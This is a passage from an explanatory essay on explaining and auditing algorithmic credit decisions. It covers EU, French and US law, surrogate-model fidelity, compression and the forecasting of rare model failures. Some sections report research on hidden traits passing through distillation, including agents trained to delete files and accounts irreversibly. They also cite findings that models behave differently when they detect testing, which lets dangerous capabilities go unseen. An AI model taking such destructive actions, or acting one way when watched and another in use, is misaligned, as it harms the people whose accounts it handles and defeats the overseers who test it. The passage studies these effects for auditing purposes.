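Gerards notes that a frozen model, unable to adapt to new data, quickly loses its relevance, which is why many systems keep learning. Officials could approve updates at intervals, but approval would mean little unless they could tell what had changed. She also doubts that human review prevents discrimination, because officials have stereotypes of their own and may be no more transparent than the program. She puts more trust in the procedural safeguards: clear criteria for reviewers, proper records, and access for courts and supervisors.

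### The French rule for administrative decisions

France's Constitutional Council had set a similar limit four years earlier, in Decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. The case concerned a law that let public bodies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council upheld the law on certain conditions. The body responsible must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. The Council therefore held that a public body may not use, as the sole basis for such a decision, an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

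The decision's second bar applies even to fixed algorithms. If a body can't disclose how its algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not make an individual decision using that algorithm alone. The person must also be able to appeal, and the body may not decide the appeal using the algorithm alone.

The French rule is clearer than the European judgment about what it forbids, since it lets an algorithm revise itself if the responsible body controls and validates the changes. It is also easier to avoid, because it covers only administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. It doesn't bind a private lender, and an official might take a decision outside it by adding little more than a signature. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that public bodies' automated systems that use AI can be made to satisfy the rule of law and the general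 principles of EU public law.

### When a partial account satisfies the law

The CJEU ruled on private credit scoring in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

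The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The complexity of the operations does not excuse the company from explaining them. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

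For scores like hers, the Court said that a national court could find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is partial, and the lender can give it without understanding its network. It might say, for example, that $1,000 less debt would have turned a refusal into an approval. The lender can look for a true statement of this kind for each refused applicant, including those whose decisions its surrogate gets wrong. A narrow but true statement seems to fit the phrase "actually applied" better than a broad, approximate rule read off the surrogate, since the network may never have applied that rule.

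The judgment also makes part of Vaassen's 2022 account of the law out of date. He had reported the view that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of individual decisions. He also worried that a minimal human role would release a company from its duties. The CJEU reduced that problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which treated producing a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Some of his objections still apply. Telling an applicant that one different value would have changed the result may not give them a realistic plan, and the Court did not say how many alternatives a company must offer.

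The EU's AI Act places duties on both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and that significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

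The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86, because it is outside the chapter that contains these duties but applies only to systems which that chapter classifies as high-risk. In any case, Article 86 adds nothing where other EU law already gives the same right, so the GDPR is likely to matter more for a fully automated credit score.

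### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the rule's official commentary, the lender must name the factors it actually considered, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to her.

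The commentary suggests a method for scoring systems. For each factor $j$, let $s_j$ be the applicant's points and $\bar{s}_j$ the average points of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender reports the factors with the largest shortfalls,

$$d_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j.$$

If the applicant got 20 points for her level of debt, against an average of 45, and 30 for the length of her credit history, against an average of 38, the shortfalls are 25 and 8, so debt ranks first. With an additive scorecard this is simple arithmetic. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender must use another tool to divide up the score, and such tools often disagree about which factors mattered most.

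In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. This in effect bars some opaque models, though it forbids no particular technique. The circular was only guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so in 2026 it doesn't depend on whether the Bureau stands by the circular. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to narrow other parts of Regulation B, including liability for practices with unequal effects, did not cover this duty.

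But the duty requires little. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A bank whose network marks people down for moving house could give only "length of residence" as its reason. The applicant would know what to change, or at least what to ask about, but the bank would not have justified the rule to her, so by Vredenburgh's standard it would have given her only part of what it owes.

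### Whether any of these rules sets a quantity

No court or statute discussed here sets a limit on how much of a model may stay unexplained, such as by requiring 95% fidelity or readable rules that cover nine cases in ten. The commentary on Regulation B comes closest to giving a number when it says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but that concerns the length of a letter. The 80% rule of thumb in employment law is a numerical threshold, but it applies to differences in outcomes between groups.

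The rules require that somebody control changes to the criteria, that the person affected be able to tell if she has grounds for a challenge, that a court be able to examine the basis of the decision, and that the stated reasons be the real ones. A high average doesn't show that any of these requirements is met. If the lender improved its surrogate until it matched the network on 99.9% of applications, it would still give the wrong output for 100 people. If one of them was refused and given reasons taken from the surrogate, she could complain under American or European law, and the 99.9% match would be no defence.

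For the same reason, a lender can comply while understanding very little of its model. It could correctly tell each refused applicant about a change in her data that would have led to approval, yet never learn that the network treats people who have moved house worse than it should. The lender owes these duties mainly to one person at a time, beginning when she asks or is refused, so it may meet all of them even if its model contains an unexplained pattern that no single applicant could notice.

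## What a simplified copy can establish about the original model

A regulator needs a description of the whole network to find a pattern that no single applicant could notice, and a surrogate is the obvious candidate. But the surrogates described so far all failed to reproduce some of the network's decisions. Better methods might remove these mismatches, or some may be unavoidable in any readable copy.

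### Why a simpler copy must differ somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that mismatches between a simplified copy and the original model are unavoidable. He measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. A rule that approves everyone who earns over $30,000 has low complexity, because a one-line program can apply it. A list of a million approvals and refusals decided by coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator added, and the same translator works for every function.

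Let $K(f)$ be the complexity of the model $f$, and $K(g)$ that of its explanation $g$. Rao's theorem is that if $K(g) < K(f)$, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$. Rao also includes a constant margin in the condition, but the argument doesn't need it.

Suppose $f$ and $g$ gave the same output on every input. Then the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so the shortest program for $f$ could be no longer than the one for $g$, and $K(f) \le K(g)$. But we assumed that $K(g) < K(f)$, so the two functions must differ on at least one input.

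This result sharpens Rudin's point that nobody would need a black box if its surrogate matched it perfectly, but it guarantees only a single mismatch. Rao uses it to show that the worst-case error of a simpler explanation is at least the smallest possible gap between the model's output and a different output. For a lender that only approves or refuses, this means the explanation must disagree with the model on at least one conceivable application. If the output is a score that can vary by any amount, the smallest gap is zero, so the bound doesn't limit how accurate the explanation can be. The bound is also the same whether the explanation is slightly shorter than the model or a thousand times shorter.

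### Can regulation have capability, readability and accuracy together?

Rao also claims that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. Regulators would have to limit model complexity, tolerate some explanation error, or stop requiring explanations that people can follow.

His argument assumes that people can understand programs only up to a certain length. If nobody restricts capabilities, some models will be more complex than that limit allows, and any explanation people can follow will differ from such a model somewhere. He then says that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but this doesn't follow, because the bound he cites does not grow with the gap. He has shown only that a readable copy of a very complex model will be wrong at least once, not that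 the error matters.

The measure is also hard to apply to actual models. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every function. If a regulator already has a program that computes the function, its length gives her an upper limit, but there is no general way to show that a much shorter program doesn't exist. For example, a network with a million weights would look complicated even if it had only learned to approve everyone who earns over $30,000, a rule that one line can explain without error.

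Program length seems to be a poor proxy for the mental effort of understanding a function, though Rao uses it as one. A price list with 10,000 entries is long, but anyone can look up a price. A few lines of code can scramble an application number into an approval or a refusal in a way that nobody could follow in their head.

Finally, the mismatch may fall on inputs that never occur. Suppose the network follows a simple rule for every real applicant but gives erratic answers for applicants aged over 200. A copy of the simple rule would differ from the network, as the theorem requires, but match it on every application the lender receives. Rao also states that a simpler explanation must have some error on average, but this example shows that the statement fails when some inputs have no chance of occurring.

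He also shows that an explanation's length need depend only on the region where the data lie. If data with 1,000 variables lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the sufficient length grows as it would for ten variables.

Rao's warning to financial regulators goes too far for a similar reason. He says that accurate explanations of models with many inputs would be exponentially long. The construction behind this claim divides the range of inputs into small boxes and lists one output for each. For a smooth function with an allowed error of 0.1, it might need 64 boxes with two inputs and over a trillion with ten. This shows that a table of that length would be enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. For example, a credit scorecard that adds up points for 36 inputs is a smooth function and fits on a page.

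Rao's advice about drafting rules is still sensible without the trilemma. If a regulator sets both a maximum length and a maximum error for explanations, some models may have no explanation that meets both limits. Rao therefore recommends that she specify the inputs that matter for her purpose, the error she will accept on those inputs, and the kinds of explanation that count.

He uses "explanation" to mean a second function that imitates the model. He suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands, but users may be able to interpret a system's output, as the article requires, without such a copy. For example, a true statement of what $1,000 less debt would have changed is short, however complex the network is.

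### When a small tree can come as close as anyone likes

How often a surrogate errs, and how large it must be to err rarely, matter more to an auditor than whether it ever errs. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study this in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* for models with yes-or-no outputs. They build decision trees from a fixed family of simple questions. The *depth* of a tree is the largest number of questions used to classify any one case. Its error is the probability that it disagrees with the model on a case drawn from some distribution $P$, which is $1 - F$ for the whole population instead of a sample.

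"A Theory of Interpretable Approximations" proves that exactly one of three things is true when a model is copied by decision trees built from a given family of yes-or-no questions. In the first case, there is some distribution of inputs on which the trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the model. In the second, they can get arbitrarily close on every distribution, but no general rate gives the depth needed for a given accuracy. An example is a model that accepts every point inside a circle of radius 1, copied by trees whose questions ask which side of a straight line a point is on. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

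| Questions allowed about a point | Result | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether it lies left or right of some vertical line | Trees can't get arbitrarily close | A longer tree won't solve the problem, so she should ask for different questions |
| Whether it lies on one side of any straight line | Trees can get arbitrarily close, but with no general rate | The lender can't promise in advance how long an accurate tree will be |
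| The same, but no points occur in a ring just outside the circle | One fixed depth is always enough | She can set a size limit that an accurate tree will always be able to meet |

Vertical lines fail because they can't separate a point inside the circle from a point outside it that lies directly above. Lines in any direction can form a many-sided shape that approximates the circle, but it needs more sides as the points get closer to the edge. If no points lie between radius 1 and 1.1, a regular octagon fits around the circle with its corners in that empty ring, so eight questions classify every possible point correctly. The octagon and the circle still differ, which is consistent with Rao's theorem, but only where there are no points.

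Bressan and colleagues rule out intermediate cases, such as models for which the depth grows slowly as the required accuracy rises, for families of questions that are not too flexible. This means that the family has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that its questions can split into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, the VC dimension is three.

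The proof starts from trees that do only a little better than guessing. If some depth $d$ is enough to beat guessing by a margin $\gamma$ on every distribution, then a majority vote among enough trees of that depth is right on every case in any finite set. One larger tree can compute the vote by asking all the smaller trees' questions in turn. The number of trees needed depends on $d$, $\gamma$ and the family of questions, but not on the accuracy wanted, and a sampling argument extends the result from finite sets to whole populations. If no such depth exists, then for every depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth achieves the margin. Mixing these distributions with weights of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on gives a single distribution that violates any rate proposed in advance.

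A fixed depth need not be a readable one. For families of any flexibility, the same starting assumption gives an upper bound on the depth needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{depth} \le \frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If trees with three questions are right 60% of the time, so that $\gamma = 0.1$, and the auditor wants 99% agreement, the bound is more than 500 questions. A much shorter tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how much data and computing it takes to find the trees.

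Even where a fixed depth is enough, a lender whose applicants change may need a new tree of that depth. An auditor therefore should not accept last year's tree just because its depth is still acceptable.

She also can't tell from a data sheet which of the three results applies. A computer accepts only finitely many inputs, so any tree that gets close enough to the network must match it exactly, and the case without a general rate disappears. But that tree may need to be enormously deep. I think she would do better to ask the lender for trees of several sizes, tested on several groups of applicants. If agreement stops improving well below 100% as the trees grow, the trees' questions probably leave out something the network uses.

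### What agreement on outputs supports

Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone with high card debt. Staff build the surrogate, a short decision tree, using records of late payments but not card debt, so the tree refuses everyone with a recent late payment. Because high card debt and recent late payments usually occur together, the tree matches the network on 96% of the lender's 100,000 applications.

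| Applicants | Late payment? | High card debt? | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | No | No | Approves | Approves |
| 26,000 | Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2,000 | Yes | No | Approves | Refuses |
| 2,000 | No | Yes | Refuses | Approves |

The tree predicts well what the network will do with similar applicants. On another random sample from the same pool, the two should again agree about 96% of the time. The tree also predicts the correct total number of refusals, 28,000, so the lender could use it to plan how many staff it needs to answer complaints.

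The tree is useless for telling people what to change. Read as an explanation, it implies that each of the 26,000 people whose refusals it correctly predicts would have been approved without the late payment. This is false for all of them, because the network would still refuse them for their card debt. They would have to pay off that debt, which is not in the tree. The problem therefore extends beyond the 4,000 mismatches, and the fidelity figure does not reflect it. Rudin made the same kind of objection to ProPublica's copy of COMPAS.

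The lender can find this out by changing one entry at a time on real applications and running the network again. The surrogate's agreement with the network on ordinary applications can't replace that test, because few applicants have one of the two facts without the other. If the surrogate matched the network on every possible combination of entries, including those that no applicant has, it would correctly predict the effect of changing any entry. It still wouldn't show how the network works inside, or whether paying off card debt makes someone more likely to repay a loan, which is a question about borrowers.

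Agreement is also weak evidence about people unlike those tested. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a region where half of the 10,000 applicants have a late payment and half have high card debt, but the two are unrelated. The tree and the network would agree on only 5,000 applications, so fidelity would fall from 96% to 50% even though neither model had changed. An auditor who has only the first figure should ask which applicants it came from, and whether they included enough people who don't fit the usual correlations.

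### Pruned and quantized copies

A lender that studies a large network and then deploys a compressed copy has to know whether its findings about the original are also true of the copy.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined the usual finding that compression reduces accuracy only slightly. Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained networks while gradually removing between 30% and 90% of the weights, and quantized trained networks to 16-bit or 8-bit weights. They repeated each version 30 times because training is partly random.

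For each of the 50,000 test images, they compared the most frequent answer from the 30 uncompressed networks with the most frequent answer from each compressed group. They called an image a *Pruning Identified Exemplar* if the two differed. They also counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than the average.

| Version | Average accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a different usual answer |
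|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

With 16-bit weights, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but its usual answer changed for about 4% of the images. Average accuracy may not show such changes, because it stays the same when a network gains as many correct answers as it loses.

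Compression mostly changed answers that were already doubtful, so these disagreements are not necessarily new mistakes. The uncompressed networks were right on only about 40% of a sample of the affected images from ImageNet, compared with 77% of images overall. When 85 people examined 1,230 images, they judged that 20% of the affected ones had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others. Many affected images also showed several objects or required a fine distinction, such as that between a rock crab and a fiddler crab. For a lender, the equivalent would be borderline applicants, for whom a small change in the model can decide whether they get a loan.

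The losses were also concentrated. Among the classes whose accuracy changed significantly, the average fall was much larger than the average rise. Pruned networks also performed worse than unpruned ones on blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual photographs, a weakness that good results on ordinary test images would not have revealed.

With 1,000 classes and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about 50 classes would seem to change by chance alone. The 58 found for 16-bit weights are therefore weak evidence of real change, but the 637 at the heaviest pruning are far more than chance would produce. Two groups of 30 uncompressed networks would probably also disagree on some images. Hooker and colleagues pruned during training and started each network afresh, so they compared groups of networks rather than one finished original with its own smaller copy. The study is good evidence that equal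 accuracy doesn't imply equal behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the lender's own copy differs from its original.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also carry over behaviour that nobody meant to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which a language model passes on a preference through data that seem unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Then they train a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

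Researchers have since disagreed about how robust this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can take. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

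Feng and colleagues point out that this comparison used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. With 25,800 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 different examples, the student with all its weights trained also acquired a strong preference. The training method therefore makes a large difference to how much data the effect needs, but the effect doesn't seem to be an artefact of LoRA.

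An auditor could easily miss a trait that a copy has picked up from its teacher. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers produced by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that called the students ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers about animals, up from 8.9% before training. When the instruction called them Qwen, their real name, the figure was 0.9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. Tests of a copy should therefore use the instructions it will run with once deployed and include open questions as well as direct ones.

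Other studies make the effect look real but hard to predict:

- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new training tasks, but when the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost every time and one for giraffes never did. It also presents a method for detecting and preventing transfer, tested on animal preferences.
- Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias such as "AI is superior to humans".
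- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that transfer follows clusters of related traits more consistently than it reproduces the teacher's own trait. If so, testing a student only for the teacher's known trait could miss a related one.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a behaviour that resembles a fault an organisation would have to answer for. They trained teacher models to delete files and accounts even when a milder action was available. The teachers then produced 400 examples of safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every example that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe" and trained student models on the rest. They then tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as deciding what to do about an account that had broken the terms of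 service.

The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. When a smaller model taught a larger one, or the reverse, the rate rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. In a version where the agents' commands took effect, 33.9% of the students' attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. Training on a teacher's examples could raise these rates for reasons unrelated to deletion, so the researchers also used a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions. They report that this general effect disappeared once agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the deletion bias remained.

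The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the main experiment, the rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting points. The training data also had some connection to deletion, because the list of available tools in each prompt still included the destructive ones. Dang and colleagues also warn that filtering can itself leave a pattern in the data as a whole that checking examples one by one would not reveal.

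All these experiments used language models, mostly with traits that the researchers had planted, so they don't show that a small credit-scoring network would pick up hidden preferences from a large one. But a lender that uses a distilled language model to handle customers' accounts can't rule out an inherited fault with the common assurance that its staff removed every bad example from the training data. Showing that the copy matches the teacher on the training task wouldn't rule one out either, since a copy can continue number sequences perfectly well and still have acquired the teacher's preference.

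### When to explain the copy afresh

The lender's reasons for wanting the model, its records of where the data came from, and its policy on which applicants to accept may all still apply to the compressed network. The lender must also explain why it compressed the original and what it checked afterwards.

If the lender used the copy to refuse an applicant, anything it tells her about her own case must come from the copy. Checking whether an explanation drawn from the original still holds usually takes little work. Suppose the lender had found that the original would have approved her with $1,000 less debt. It can run the copy on her application as submitted and again with $1,000 less debt. If both versions are refused, that explanation is false for her.

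A surrogate may survive, with a larger error. Let $f$ be the original, $g$ its surrogate and $h$ the compressed copy, and write $F(g, h)$ for the share of applications on which $g$ and $h$ agree. The surrogate and the copy can disagree only where at least one of them disagrees with the original, so

$$1 - F(g,h) \;\le\; \big(1 - F(g,f)\big) + \big(1 - F(f,h)\big).$$

If the tree and the copy each match the original on 96% of applications, they match each other on at least 92%. They might agree on every application, if both differ from the original on the same 4,000. The lender can find out by running both on the same data. The result would apply only to applicants similar to those in the data, and it would compare only the outputs of the tree and the copy.

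Claims about what happens inside the network carry over least well. Pruning removes some of the connections that an explanation may have described, and a distilled student may have a different design. With a language model, researchers would have to refit any map of internal features, and such maps already leave some of the original's activity unexplained. Quantization keeps the connections and rounds their weights, so an earlier explanation is more likely to hold. The lender would still have to test it, since even with 16-bit weights, the usual answer differed for about 4% of Hooker's images.

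The lender should also repeat its tests on borderline cases, unusual inputs and any fault it found in the original, even if overall accuracy hasn't changed. If the two models give identical outputs on every input the system will accept, the lender's conclusions about the original's outputs also hold for the copy. Otherwise, it should do this work before using the copy to decide cases, and again whenever someone compresses or retrains the copy. It also needs to keep the original so that, if a fault appears later, it can check whether the original has the same fault or compression introduced it, and so whether the people who built the large model or the people who shrank it should answer for it.

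## Whether a small unexplained share means a small risk

A lender that has tested its network and its surrogate tree may still report only that the two agree on 96% of 100,000 applications. From that figure, a regulator can learn only how many of the network's decisions the tree fails to match. The risk also depends on who those 4,000 applicants are and how much a bad decision would harm each of them, so she could easily underestimate it from the percentage alone.

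If $N$ is the number of cases, $F$ the fidelity and $\bar{h}$ the average harm per unexplained case, the total harm from unexplained cases is

$$H = N\,(1 - F)\,\bar{h}.$$

Fidelity is only one of the quantities needed to estimate risk. Suppose that 3,900 of the mismatches concern credit cards, where a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $50, and 100 concern mortgages, where it costs $20,000. If the network had wrongly refused all of these people, the refusals would cost the card applicants $195,000 in total and the mortgage applicants $2 million. Those 100 mortgage applications, 0.1% of all applications, would account for over 90% of the possible harm. The actual harm may be much smaller, since the network can be right where the tree fails to predict its decision.

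### Where the mismatches fall

Suppose that 5,000 of the applicants are under 25. The same overall fidelity is compatible with very different results for them.

| How the 4,000 mismatches fall | Among the 5,000 under 25 | Among the other 95,000 | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 200 (4%) | 3,800 (4%) | 96% |
| Half of them on people under 25 | 2,000 (40%) | 2,000 (2.1%) | 96% |

If a group makes up a share $w$ of all cases, its unexplained share can be as high as $(1-F)/w$, capped at 100%. For the under-25s, that is $0.04/0.05$, or 80%. The tree could be wrong about every member of a group of 4,000 people or fewer.

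Real mismatches can be quite uneven across groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* describes an audit of four data sets in which overall fidelity was always above 85%. On records of law students, LIME's imitation of a neural network was 21.4 percentage points less faithful for one racial group than on average. In the intensive-care and reoffending data, no group was more than 1.2 points below average, although a measure based on ranking patients showed a gap of up to 8.1 points between the sexes. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the smallest, and training the surrogate on equal numbers from each group didn't reliably help.

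The lender therefore has to count the mismatches in each group. This is easy for groups in its records, and a regulator could set a minimum fidelity for each one. For groups nobody has thought of, the lender could train a second small tree to predict which applications end in a mismatch, then see which kinds of applicant it picks out. Some of these groups will stand out only by chance. Even if the mismatches fell at random, a group of 50 people would have five or more of them about one time in twenty, so the lender should check any suspicious group on new applications.

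A surrogate can also match a model closely and still look fairer than the model it describes.

### What a clean review rules out

Someone has to read the files to find out how much harm the mismatches do. Even if an experienced loan officer reads 300 of the 4,000, chosen at random, and finds no unjustified refusals, there may still be some among the other 3,700.

Let $p$ be the share of mismatches that are unjustified refusals. The chance that $n$ independent cases contain none of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

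$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean cases the upper bound is 1%, or 40 of the 4,000 people (more precisely 38, because the 300 files come from the same 4,000). If the officer had found one unjustified refusal, the bound would have risen to about 1.6%, or 63 people.

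If the officer drew a random 300 from all 100,000 applications instead of from the mismatches, the sample would include only about 12 mismatches. Even if none of those 12 were an unjustified refusal, up to 22% of all mismatches, or nearly 900 people, still could be. Small groups pose the same problem when the officer samples only mismatches. If under-25s account for 200 of the mismatches, about 15 of those will be in the sample. Even if the officer finds no unjustified refusals among them, up to 18% of the group's mismatches could still be unjustified refusals.

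The rule assumes a random sample of independent cases, and it applies to future applicants only if they resemble the ones sampled. Staff may instead pull the files that are easiest to read. Three hundred files from one branch may all reflect one manager's habits, in which case they provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases. A recession can also change who applies, so that future applicants differ from those in the sample. Finally, if the officer recognises only half of the unjustified refusals she reads, the bound doubles to 80 people.

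Inputs to language models are even less stable. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one example, a paraphrase raised it ten-thousandfold. Answers also vary when the question stays the same. When the researchers took Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A clean result on a test with one answer per question is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when many people ask the same thing.

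A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In that case, even a very large random sample of test questions would not reliably show how the model behaves in real use.

### Projecting rare behaviour from small tests

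Rarer failures also take more tests to rule out. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and people send language models billions of queries a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating the probability $p$ that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1% and one with 0.001% will probably both look safe if someone tries each once, but the first is a much stronger warning.

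They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top end:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they find the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed, which is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability. In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries might give the first two rows below, and the fitted line would give the others.

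| One query in | Score | Probability of the unwanted behaviour | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 7% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

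They also point out that a system can be risky even if no single query is especially dangerous. The probability of at least one failure in $n$ queries is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

The lender could use the same idea by scoring well-qualified applicants on how close the network came to refusing them. The forecast would depend mainly on the assumption that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the sources differ.

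### How the forecasts have held up

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their risk score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246.

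This is a serious failure, but it concerns one behaviour and a very small test. With a similar score and 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts for one of these models were slightly too high on average. Forecasts for several other scores, such as reply length, were also too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method can go badly wrong because a line through the ten worst scores describes only the kinds of input that the test contains. If one application in 3,000 is of an unusual kind that the network handles terribly, a random test of 300 applications has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 applications will contain about 33. A better line or better statistics won't help if the ordinary applications carry no information about the unusual ones.

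They therefore propose changing the model instead, by training it so that forecasts from small tests are accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that this training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so testers should also use measures that were not used in training.

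Angell and colleagues got a more favourable result. Risk estimates for 30% of their queries were good predictors of the worst case among the other 70%. However, their test was easier because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first. They also split reworded questions at random, so versions of the same question would have ended up in both sets.

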